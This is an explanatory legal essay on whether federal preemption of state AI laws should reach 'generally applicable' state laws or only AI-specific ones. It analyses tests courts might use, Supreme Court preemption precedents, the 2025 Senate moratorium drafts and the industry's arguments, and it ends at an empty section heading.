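# Should federal AI preemption override generally applicable state laws or only AI-specific statutes?

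## What makes a state law "generally applicable", and how would a court decide?

Congress and the states can both regulate artificial intelligence in the United States, but the states have made most of the law so far. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to override some of these state laws, mainly so that companies face one set of rules instead of fifty. Most of the proposals would exempt "generally applicable" laws. The phrase roughly covers the ordinary law of fraud, discrimination and negligence, which binds a company whether or not it uses AI. It is unsettled which other laws the phrase covers, and the answer would decide which state laws survive.

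### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks valid federal law above state law. A court that finds a state law preempted will refuse to enforce it. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply order the states to stop legislating; the federal law has to regulate private actors in some way.

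Two forms of preemption matter here. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the failed 2025 moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, would have worked this way. In conflict preemption, a court infers displacement without such language, either because nobody could obey both the state and the federal law or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

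A statute with an express preemption clause often also has a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. The exemption for generally applicable laws is a savings clause. It limits which state laws the express clause overrides, but it may not prevent conflict preemption, as an airbag case discussed below shows.

### The definition, and where it runs out

A generally applicable law applies to AI only as it applies to other conduct or technology. A statute against consumer fraud is a clear example. An AI-specific law singles out AI models, systems, developers or users for its requirements, as California's SB 53 clearly does by requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices.

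In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Charlie Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means for AI. Courts have interpreted the phrase in other preemption disputes, but LawAI's search found no case that does much to clarify its meaning here. Bullock expects years of litigation, with different courts reaching different results.

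He points to two kinds of law that the basic definition does not classify. Some laws never mention AI, although the legislature obviously passed them because of it, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act on copying singers' voices. Others are older laws that nobody wrote with AI in mind but that burden AI more than other technology.

A court could apply any of three tests to such laws. Under a facial test, the court looks only at whether the law's text names the forbidden subject. Under a functional test, it looks at what the law does in practice, whatever the text names. Under a burden test, it considers whether the law burdens AI more heavily than comparable technology. The choice of test hardly matters for SB 53 or a fraud statute, but it can matter a great deal for the laws in between.

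### One employer, three laws

Suppose a company with offices in New York City and Chicago asks job applicants to record a video interview. Software from an outside developer scores each recording, partly by measuring the applicant's face, and the company meets only those who score above a cut-off. Women fall below the cut-off far more often than men.

At least three laws might apply. The first is an ordinary state employment discrimination statute, which forbids hiring practices that screen out one sex without a business justification and never mentions AI. The second is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and it requires them to publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Although this is a city ordinance, a preemption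 clause can cover local laws as well as state ones, as the 2025 proposal did. The third is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to give written notice and get consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue companies that do not. It does not mention AI either, but it often applies to software that analyses faces.

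A facial test is easy to apply to these three laws. The discrimination statute and the biometric law survive, but Local Law 144 falls because its definition of a covered tool names machine learning and artificial intelligence. The city could reply that the definition also lists statistical modelling and data analytics, so the ordinance governs automated scoring in general. That is a fair description, but the ordinance would still fail a facial test because its text names artificial intelligence.

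A functional test gives the same answer for Local Law 144, and would still do so if the city deleted those words and kept the audit. The discrimination statute governs the results of hiring, however the employer selects people. The company can comply by dropping the software, lowering the cut-off for everyone or going back to human reviewers, so the statute should survive. The argument for survival is weaker if the rejected women sue the developer, who can argue that it can comply only by rebuilding the model. Such suits are harder to bring. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that discrimination liability ordinarily falls on the employer or landlord, and only after the harm has happened. They contrast this with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which put duties on developers before anyone had used their systems. Colorado has since replaced that act with a lighter one, but the contrast still shows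 the difference between a general duty and an AI-specific one.

A functional test is hard to apply to the biometric law. The statute requires the employer to get consent, just as it would if the company installed a fingerprint time clock. But the developer may have trained the software on thousands of recorded faces, and for it the consent requirement is a condition on building the model at all. A court could reasonably find the law generally applicable in a suit against the employer and an interference with AI development in a suit against the developer.

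Under a burden test, the result depends on what the AI system is compared with. Local Law 144 fails against almost any comparator, since a company whose human managers reject women at the same rate as the software needs no audit. The discrimination statute imposes the same duty whether a manager or software makes the decision. A company might object that software keeps a score for every applicant and so makes a disparity easier to prove, but if that counted as a special burden, hardly any law would be generally applicable. The biometric law burdens software that analyzes an applicant's video no more than it burdens a fingerprint clock, which needs the same consent. But if the comparison is with a recruiter who watches the same video and needs no consent form, the law burdens only the software. The phrase "generally applicable" doesn't specify which of these a judge should treat as the comparable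 technology.

| Law | Facial test | Functional test | Burden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination statute that never mentions AI | Survives | Survives against the employer; less certain against the developer | Survives |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Survives | Probably survives against the employer; doubtful against the developer | Depends on the comparison |

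Courts can also find only part of a statute preempted. Frazier and Thierer imagine a state that amends its general privacy law so that only companies using AI must carry out impact assessments. On their reading of the moratorium, the privacy law would have survived, but the amendment might have been preempted. They advise states to write neutral laws, for instance by strengthening discrimination law for all automated decision systems used in lending, whether or not they use AI. That would help under some tests, but not under a burden test that compared the lending software with a human loan officer.

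### How much depends on Congress's wording

Congress can settle much of this question through the wording of the statute. In decades of preemption cases under the federal statutes on pensions, airlines, arbitration, meat and cars, the Supreme Court has treated general state laws quite differently from one statute to the next.

ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" a benefit plan. In *Mackey v. Lanier Collection Agency & Service, Inc.* (1988), a collection agency had won judgments against 23 workers and wanted the vacation money their benefit plan held for them. Georgia had a general garnishment law, which lets a creditor collect from whoever holds the debtor's money, and a separate provision protecting ERISA plans from garnishment. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the separate provision because its text singled out ERISA plans. Georgia may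 have meant to help the plans, but Justice White wrote that legislative "good intentions" could not save the provision. The Court held by five votes to four that ERISA did not override the general law, even though the plan's trustees complained about the cost of answering garnishment orders.

The reasoning in *Mackey* gives states less protection than the result suggests. The Court struck down the law that named benefit plans and upheld the one that did not, which looks like a facial test. But White called the question about the general law a close one and accepted that ERISA could override laws that never mention benefit plans. He spared garnishment largely because Congress had allowed people to sue the plans and had supplied no other means of collecting what they won. An AI statute might contain no similar evidence of what Congress intended. *Mackey* also points to a risk for the industry,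 because a clause with ERISA's wording and no exceptions would override state laws that name AI even if they favour AI companies.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave general laws much less protection in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* (1992). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce any law "relating to" an airline's rates, routes or services. State attorneys general proposed to enforce the fare advertising section of their guidelines for airlines through their ordinary consumer protection statutes. Texas argued that the federal act overrode only laws addressed to the airline industry, not laws of general applicability, an argument that the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* also recounts. The Court rejected it five to three. Justice Scalia wrote that an exception for general statutes would create "an utterly irrational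 loophole", because a state could do with a general law exactly what it could not do with a specific one.

*Morales* should worry anyone who assumes general laws are safe from preemption by default, but it has limits. The attorneys general had written the guidelines for the airline industry alone, so Texas was using a general statute to enforce an airline-specific rule. Scalia also allowed that some state laws affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" for the act to displace them, and he denied that the ruling would lead to airlines being exempt from state gambling laws. Texas also had a savings clause that preserved existing remedies under state law, but the Court gave it little weight because it was a general provision left over from before deregulation. A court would find it much harder to disregard a savings clause that Congress wrote for the AI statute itself and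 that named generally applicable laws.

Scalia added that if Congress had wanted only the narrow effect Texas claimed, it would have forbidden states to "regulate" rates, because a law regulates a matter only if it is "specifically directed toward" it. This distinction also matters for drafting AI bills, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) compares three phrases. "Relating to" is the broadest. "Expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial email, imposes a facial test. "Specifically regulating", from a 2026 House discussion draft, falls between them. No existing preemption statute uses the last phrase, but Bullock expects courts to read it functionally, because they have read other clauses that way to stop states from drafting around them.

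His main example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a slaughterhouse's premises, facilities and operations that add to or differ from its own. After an undercover video showed workers dragging and shocking sick cows, California required slaughterhouses to immediately kill any animal that could not walk, and banned them from processing it or selling the meat. The state's defenders argued that at least the sales ban was about commerce, since it took effect only after the slaughterhouse had finished its operations. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to run their operations as California wished. She reasoned that if such a ban were allowed, any state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a ban on selling the meat.

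The analogy to AI is close. A state that may not regulate how developers train models might instead forbid anyone to deploy a model unless the developer had trained it in a certain way. Under *National Meat*, that law would probably be preempted. But California's statute named slaughterhouses, so the case concerns a state indirectly regulating the forbidden subject and offers little guidance on a neutral law that happens to reach it. The federal clause was also broader than "specifically regulating", and Bullock concedes the same of every case he relies on. A state could also cite Scalia's remark in *Morales* against him. A law "specifically directed toward" AI sounds like one that a legislature aimed at AI, and it is hard to say that of an Illinois statute from 2008.

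A case on arbitration is the better guide to laws with neutral wording. The Federal Arbitration Act has no express preemption clause. It requires courts to treat an agreement to arbitrate like any other contract, so a state may apply its generally applicable contract rules but may not make special ones for arbitration. Kentucky's highest court had held that a person with power of attorney could not sign an arbitration agreement giving up a relative's right to go to court unless the power of attorney expressly allowed it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule by seven votes to one because it singled out arbitration agreements for disfavoured treatment, according to SCOTUSblog's summary, *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (2017). Kentucky's court had tied its rule to the right to a jury trial, and the main effect of an arbitration agreement is to give up that right. *Supreme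 Court Confirms Federal Arbitration Act's Broad Preemption of State Law* (Daly and Taticchi, 2017) quotes the key passage, in which the Court condemned rules against contracts that "(oh so coincidentally) have the defining features of arbitration agreements".

If courts carried this approach over to AI, a state could not avoid preemption by regulating "any system that produces humanlike conversation" without mentioning AI. Laws passed in response to AI but written in neutral terms would be at some risk. The Illinois biometric law would look safer, since fingerprints and hand scans are not defining features of AI. The approach also leaves states room to make new law. According to Amundsen Davis' *U.S. Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to Nursing Home Arbitration Agreements*, a footnote in the decision confirms that state courts may announce new rules in arbitration cases if those rules apply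 generally.

### What a savings clause leaves exposed

A state law that passes whatever test the court adopts and falls within the savings clause can still be preempted. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. Federal safety rules had required some, but not all, 1987 cars to have a restraint that works without the driver's help, such as an airbag, and Honda had complied. The federal statute had an express preemption clause and a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

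In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the savings clause kept the express preemption clause from reaching negligence suits but did not rule out conflict preemption. By five votes to four, the Court then found a conflict. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of devices and phased them in, partly to reduce costs and partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. A jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan. Justice Breyer did not deny that Congress could protect even conflicting lawsuits, but he found no sign that it had.

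A negligence suit against an AI developer could fail in the same way. If a federal agency deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards, a developer sued over its choice could raise Honda's defence, even under a statute that expressly saved negligence law. Much depends on the purpose of the federal standard. Breyer accepted that state suits can demand more than a federal standard that sets only a minimum. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same analysis to a suit over a rear seat belt and let it proceed, because giving manufacturers a choice had not been an important aim of the federal rule. A bare moratorium, with no federal safety standard behind it, would give a developer much less support for this defence.

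### Whether doubt favours the states

States can also invoke the presumption against preemption, under which courts do not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". Frazier and Thierer thought the presumption might lead courts to read an ambiguous AI moratorium narrowly, though they noted that lawyers dispute whether it applies when a statute has an express preemption clause.

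The Supreme Court has moved away from the presumption against preemption, which favours the states. In 2008, in *Altria Group v. Good*, a case about cigarette advertising, it still said that when an express clause has two plausible readings, courts should ordinarily take the one that disfavours preemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) overstates the slaughterhouse decision in saying that it eliminated the presumption in express cases, since Kagan's opinion never discusses the presumption. *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) is clearer authority. There the Court wrote that when a statute has an express clause, it applies no presumption and looks to the clause's plain wording. Some lower courts have resisted, including the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which kept applying the presumption to injury claims because,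 in its view, the Puerto Rico case had not involved the states' traditional powers.

So the presumption might decide a close case in a sympathetic court, but a state would be unwise to rely on it. A state would be no safer under conflict preemption, since the majority in *Geier* refused to put any "special burden" on a company that claims a conflict. To defend its biometric law against the maker of the interview software, Illinois would have to rely mainly on the wording of the savings clause. If that wording were only "generally applicable", both sides would have a reasonable argument.

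## What did the 2025 moratorium exempt, and would the exemption have worked?

Congress first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, when House Republicans put a moratorium into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium went through several drafts before the Senate removed it on July 1. Every draft exempted generally applicable laws in some form, and supporters insisted that ordinary consumer protection and civil rights law was safe. No draft guaranteed that. The last one named particular laws to protect them, but may have left some of them less protected.

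| Draft | Ban | What a generally applicable law needed to survive | Separate exemption for criminal laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 13 | Ten years, every state | Equal treatment of comparable non-AI systems | No |
| House, May 22 | Ten years, every state | Equal treatment of comparable non-AI systems | Yes |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June 5 | Ten years, as a condition of broadband money | No further condition, except on fees | No |
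| Cruz–Blackburn, June 29 | Five years, for states taking new broadband money | No "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | No |

### The House text

The first version of the moratorium, section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The third term extended the ban well beyond what most people would call AI, to any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. An ordinary credit score and a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants both seem to fit that definition.

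The exemption was narrower than its supporters' summaries suggested. A state could enforce a generally applicable law that put requirements on AI only if the law imposed them "in the same manner" on non-AI models and systems that "provide comparable functions". This was a version of the burden test, and the committee had at least tried to specify what AI should be compared with.

In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, a collection of eight comments (Hendrix, 2025), Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports objected that some uses of AI have no non-AI equivalent. His examples were realistic deepfakes, self-driving cars, facial recognition and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants, all of which he thought possible only because of AI. A state could argue that a law regulating such a use treats nothing unequally, since there is no comparable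 system for it to cover. But the exemption required the law to impose its requirement on comparable systems, which is hard to do if none exist. Brookman expected the courts to take years to settle the point.

The definition of automated decision systems made this problem worse. For the employer that uses software to score video interviews, the closest non-AI equivalent is a conventional statistical formula for ranking applicants. But that formula is itself an automated decision system, so the text ruled it out as a comparator, and a human recruiter is hardly a "model" or a "system". On a strict reading, even a discrimination statute that never mentions AI could have failed the condition, because nothing was left to compare the software with. A court would probably have looked for a way to avoid that result, but it would have found little support in the wording.

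State privacy laws were also in doubt. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell thought whole privacy statutes were unlikely to be preempted, but she expected states to lose their provisions on automated decisions. She listed 17 states, from California to Texas, that let people opt out of profiling. These laws usually define profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, so the opt-out doesn't apply when a person does the same by hand. It is therefore hard to describe the opt-out as a rule that treats AI like everything else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that backed the moratorium, told Hendrix that generally applicable privacy rules would be unaffected. His view is compatible with Cantwell's because a court can hold that part of a statute is preempted and leave the rest in force.

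Other supporters thought the exemption hardly mattered, because the ban was narrow. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the only question was whether a law singled out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that to regulate something is to control it, as a speed limit regulates lorries without mentioning them. Justice Scalia had used "regulate" in the narrower sense in *Morales*, which gave Chilson some support. But if the ban never reached general laws, they would not have needed an exemption. The House then made Chilson's reading harder to defend by extending the ban to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, since a general law can limit AI without being aimed at it.

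Venzke also found a more basic defect: the exemption joined its conditions with "and". Roughly, a state law had to meet all three of these conditions to qualify: promote AI or streamline procedures for adopting it, put no special requirements on it, and charge no unreasonable fee. Read literally, the exemption would not have covered a fraud statute, however neutral, because such a statute does not exist to promote AI. A court could have treated each condition as a separate exemption, but then any law that charged no fee would have been exempt and the moratorium would have banned almost nothing. The drafters presumably meant to exempt laws that either promoted AI or treated it neutrally, so long as any fee was reasonable. But they did not write that, and the House kept the "and" when it revised the text.

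Jake Karr, who was then running New York University's technology law clinic, gave Hendrix the most balanced assessment of the House text. He found the "same manner" standard confusing and the ban as a whole overbroad, but he thought it contained a sound idea. He thought many state technology laws had been rash and open to constitutional challenge because they targeted particular companies or technologies, while broader ones, including the Illinois biometric law, had brought real benefits. He advised states to stop singling out AI whether or not Congress preempted them. But the biometric law he praised might have failed the "comparable functions" condition.

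The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported two late changes to the moratorium. It now covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce", which probably excluded very little, and it exempted criminal laws. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) quotes the exemption, which covered any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for making a sexually explicit deepfake, even under a statute that named AI. Cantwell pointed out that the victim might have lost the right to sue under a similar civil statute. States could also have used the exemption to get round the ban by attaching a criminal fine to almost any AI rule, although a court might then have let them enforce only the fine.

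### The link to broadband money

The Senate could not easily pass the House text unchanged. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill that does not affect the budget or affects it only incidentally. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, judged that a standalone ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to survive such an objection.

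Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the problem by making the ban a condition of federal spending. He attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that helps states extend internet access, and added $500 million to the fund. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explains that the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the spending. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted Cruz's version on June 22, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

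Cruz and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then disagreed about how much money states could lose. The June 5 draft, printed in full in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), withheld any further BEAD money from a state that broke the ban. A later June draft was meant to apply the condition only to the new $500 million, and Cruz maintained that no other money was at risk. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it still applied to the whole program. The Commerce Department had already allocated Utah $317 million, for example, but the state had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that Utah could not do so without certifying that it complied with the ban.

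LawAI's reading fell between the two. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, agreed with Cruz that the main condition covered only new money. But the draft also let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the ban, without distinguishing new funds from old. A state that took any of the $500 million and then broke the ban, even by accident, could have lost its entire BEAD award. Refusing the new money was safer, but if the department withdrew the state's old award for some other reason, such as poor performance, the ban would apply to any replacement.

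This gave states a strong reason to be cautious about what counted as generally applicable. If the Commerce Department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received less than $4 million. To accept it, Utah would have had to risk $317 million on its lawyers' view of which of its laws were exempt. Bullock and Arnold also thought that private companies could probably sue to enforce the ban, as the airlines had done in *Morales*, so a state could not have protected itself just by reaching an understanding with the department.

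Cruz's committee had meanwhile rewritten the exemption. The June 5 draft kept the "same manner" condition only for fees and bonds, and otherwise protected requirements imposed under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". That removed the problem Brookman had raised, because nobody had to find a comparable non-AI system. But the draft didn't define "generally applicable law", gave courts only one example of it, and kept the stray "and".

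The Senate text dropped the exemption for criminal laws. A state that accepted the condition could no longer count on enforcing a criminal statute against AI deepfakes unless it could show that the statute was generally applicable. Cantwell's summary discussed the House and Senate texts together, and it was right only about the House text when it said that criminal laws would survive.

Cruz told Axios (2025) that the moratorium would not affect laws that aren't specific to technology, such as consumer protection and intellectual property laws. He was probably right about an ordinary consumer fraud statute, provided a court overlooked the "and" in the exemption. The harder cases were laws that legislatures had written in general terms but with AI in mind, and one of these mattered a great deal to a Republican senator whose support Cruz wanted.

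### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which in March 2024 became the first state to pass a law protecting performers from AI impersonation. The ELVIS Act ("Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security") added the voice to the state's right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. According to Cantwell's summary, the act applies whether a recording contains a person's actual voice or a simulation. Cantwell mistakenly grouped it with laws that "specifically call out AI". The act would pass a facial test but would be less likely to pass a functional one.

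In late June, Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported that Cruz was certain the draft did not affect the ELVIS Act. Blackburn was not certain, and on June 29 the two senators agreed on new language, which appears in full in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. The new language cut the ban to five years. It also fixed the exemption's grammar so that a law could qualify either by promoting AI or by being generally applicable, with the limit on fees applying in both cases.

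The main change was to add examples of generally applicable laws: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as "a body of common law". The law also had to be one that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

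Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the condition probably cancelled the protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their outputs, so AI companies would have borne nearly all of its burden and would have called that burden disproportionate. A court might then have refused to enforce the law, even though Congress had plainly meant to save it.

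Arnold and Bullock considered and rejected another reading, in which the condition applies only to "a body of common law", the phrase directly before it, and the named statutes are protected unconditionally. Courts do often attach a trailing phrase to the nearest item in a list, but here a comma separates the condition from the list, which suggests that it applies to every item. Arnold and Bullock added that common law is general by nature and so unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act easily could.

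Arnold and Bullock were probably right about the grammar, but the ELVIS Act might still have qualified for the exemption. The text did not specify what the burden had to be proportionate to. They assumed a comparison with the burden on other technology, which Tennessee would lose. But the reference to the law's "broader underlying purposes" suggests a comparison with the law's aims. A state can hardly protect singers from voice cloning without burdening the companies that clone voices, so a burden no heavier than necessary might not have been "undue". A judge who knew why Congress had listed voice and likeness would have had good reason to prefer this reading. Arnold and Bullock's more modest claim, that the wording would almost certainly cause litigation, is hard to dispute.

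The condition also put ordinary negligence suits at more risk. The June 5 draft had protected common law with no burden condition, but the condition now applied to common law on either reading of the sentence. This supports one of Cantwell's objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Families and school districts were suing social media companies over algorithms that they alleged had addicted children or shown them harmful material. An algorithm that recommends videos may well be an automated decision system, and the companies could have argued that liability was an undue burden on it.

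Some of Cantwell's other claims were weaker. She warned that states would lose decades-old robocall laws, including one that Arkansas passed in 1981, but a machine that dials through a list and plays a recording produces no score or recommendation and is not AI in any usual sense. She also said that states and parents would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden. The text did not say who had the burden of proof, though a court might well have placed it on whoever claimed the exemption.

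The R Street Institute defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the list only clarified that the moratorium had always left general laws alone, and that critics were frightening people about the closing phrase. It also expected states to exploit the exemption by passing AI rules that avoided the word "AI". This worry is fair for the June 5 draft, and the burden condition would have helped prevent such evasion. But a condition strict enough to catch disguised AI laws would also threaten the ELVIS Act, which is worded neutrally but aimed at AI in practice. R Street did not explain how a court could distinguish the ELVIS Act from a disguised AI law.

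### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

Blackburn welcomed the deal but abandoned it within about a day. She explained in a statement to Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy framework.

The law professor Alvin Hung develops the second objection at length in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), using the House version of the moratorium. He mainly objects that it would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them. When Congress limited state power over air pollution, it directed a federal agency to set standards, but the moratorium directed no agency to write AI rules. If a court had found that a state law did not qualify for the exemption, the people that law protected might therefore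 have had no equivalent federal law to rely on for up to ten years.

Hung is less reliable on the text. He writes that the section left its main terms undefined and made no exceptions for matters such as civil rights, but the bill defined all three covered terms and exempted generally applicable laws, though badly. He also treats the ban as field preemption, in which courts infer from thorough federal regulation that states have no room to act, and doubts that courts would accept it without a federal scheme. But the ban was express preemption, which does not require a thorough federal scheme. Hung's question about whether Congress may simply forbid states to act is better founded, though Cruz's version, which made the ban a condition on a grant, would have raised a different constitutional question about how far Congress can use money to pressure states.

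On June 30 Blackburn introduced an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 the next day, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The size of the majority is misleading because it included Cruz, who had spent a month trying to save the moratorium and had not turned against it. IAPP reported that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn backed out, so the vote might have been close a day earlier. Her statement is good evidence that the burden condition helped to destroy the deal, but much weaker evidence that a better exemption would have saved it, because she also wanted federal protections first. Other Republicans objected on different grounds. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described concern about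 states' rights, and Mintz reported that some senators did not want to put broadband money at risk. The Senate never voted on the exemption separately, so nobody knows how many of the 99 would have accepted a moratorium that clearly left general laws alone.

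## Who wants which state laws overridden, and why?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that ordinary fraud, discrimination and negligence laws should still apply to AI. They disagree about whether federal law should override AI-specific state laws, and about how broadly states may apply ordinary laws in cases against AI developers.

### Override AI-specific laws and keep general ones

In March 2025 OpenAI urged the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Google asked the same month for preemption of state rules on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. By June, lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft wanted the Senate to pass the moratorium, according to the Financial Times.

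Supporters of overriding only AI-specific statutes argue that general law already punishes the harms people fear from AI, and that fifty sets of AI rules would burden a single national market. R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* counts more than 1,200 AI-related proposals in 2025, of which more than 180 passed. The count doesn't show how often the laws conflict. A company can easily obey both one state's ban on sexual deepfakes and another's rule on hiring software, for example.

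The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the most detailed argument about cost. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that audits and impact assessments burden start-ups most, because they often have no lawyer on staff. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. The study is evidence that paperwork hurts small firms, but the privacy law applies across the whole European Union, so a uniform federal rule with the same paperwork would hurt them too.

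The firm wants Congress to govern how companies develop models and the states to police harmful uses, rather than dividing state laws into AI-specific and general ones. It raises no constitutional objection to a New York proposal on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, even though that proposal is AI-specific. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls for a national standard on frontier safety but would leave states free to act on youth protection, electricity and AI education. A preemption clause that overrode every AI-specific law would go further than either company's published argument supports.

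Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that the Constitution already restrains the states. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state law that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce and apply even when Congress hasn't legislated. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy think New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, might fail this test. A company could train a model in another state, never deal with anyone in New York, and still face liability because someone else deployed the model there.

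The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although the cost fell largely on farmers in other states. Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Four of them dissented and would have sent the case back for a lower court to weigh that burden against the law's benefits. California won because the fifth, Justice Barrett, thought judges could not weigh the farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. Perault and Ramaswamy are therefore not quite right that a majority found the burden insufficient, or that the four dissenters would have invalidated the law.

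Barrett's reasoning makes AI safety laws harder to challenge, because a reduced chance of catastrophe is also hard to weigh against compliance costs. Andreessen Horowitz has more or less conceded that this weighing is difficult in practice, with Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) writing in *The Evidence Gap* that judges "almost never have the data" to do it well. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) accepts that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine and proposes a different theory, under which states may not obstruct the structural conditions of the union.

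Congress can override a state law even if it is constitutional, so it does not need any of these theories. The argument also applies to both AI-specific and general laws. A negligence verdict in one state can force a developer to rebuild a model it sells nationwide, and juries in different states can reach different verdicts about the same model.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accuses the industry of contradicting itself about whether general law is enough. Companies tell Congress that ordinary law covers AI. But when families sue over suicides or violence that they connect with chatbots, developers argue that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy.

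Defendants are entitled to raise these defences, which do not always work. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. But the defences show that "general law already covers this" is a prediction about how courts will rule. If a court accepts them after Congress has overridden the AI-specific laws, the injured person may have no claim. Lehane also weakens the industry's case by arguing in the article that frontier policy should prevent harm beforehand "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward", since general law mostly provides the latter.

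### Limit general laws when they apply to AI

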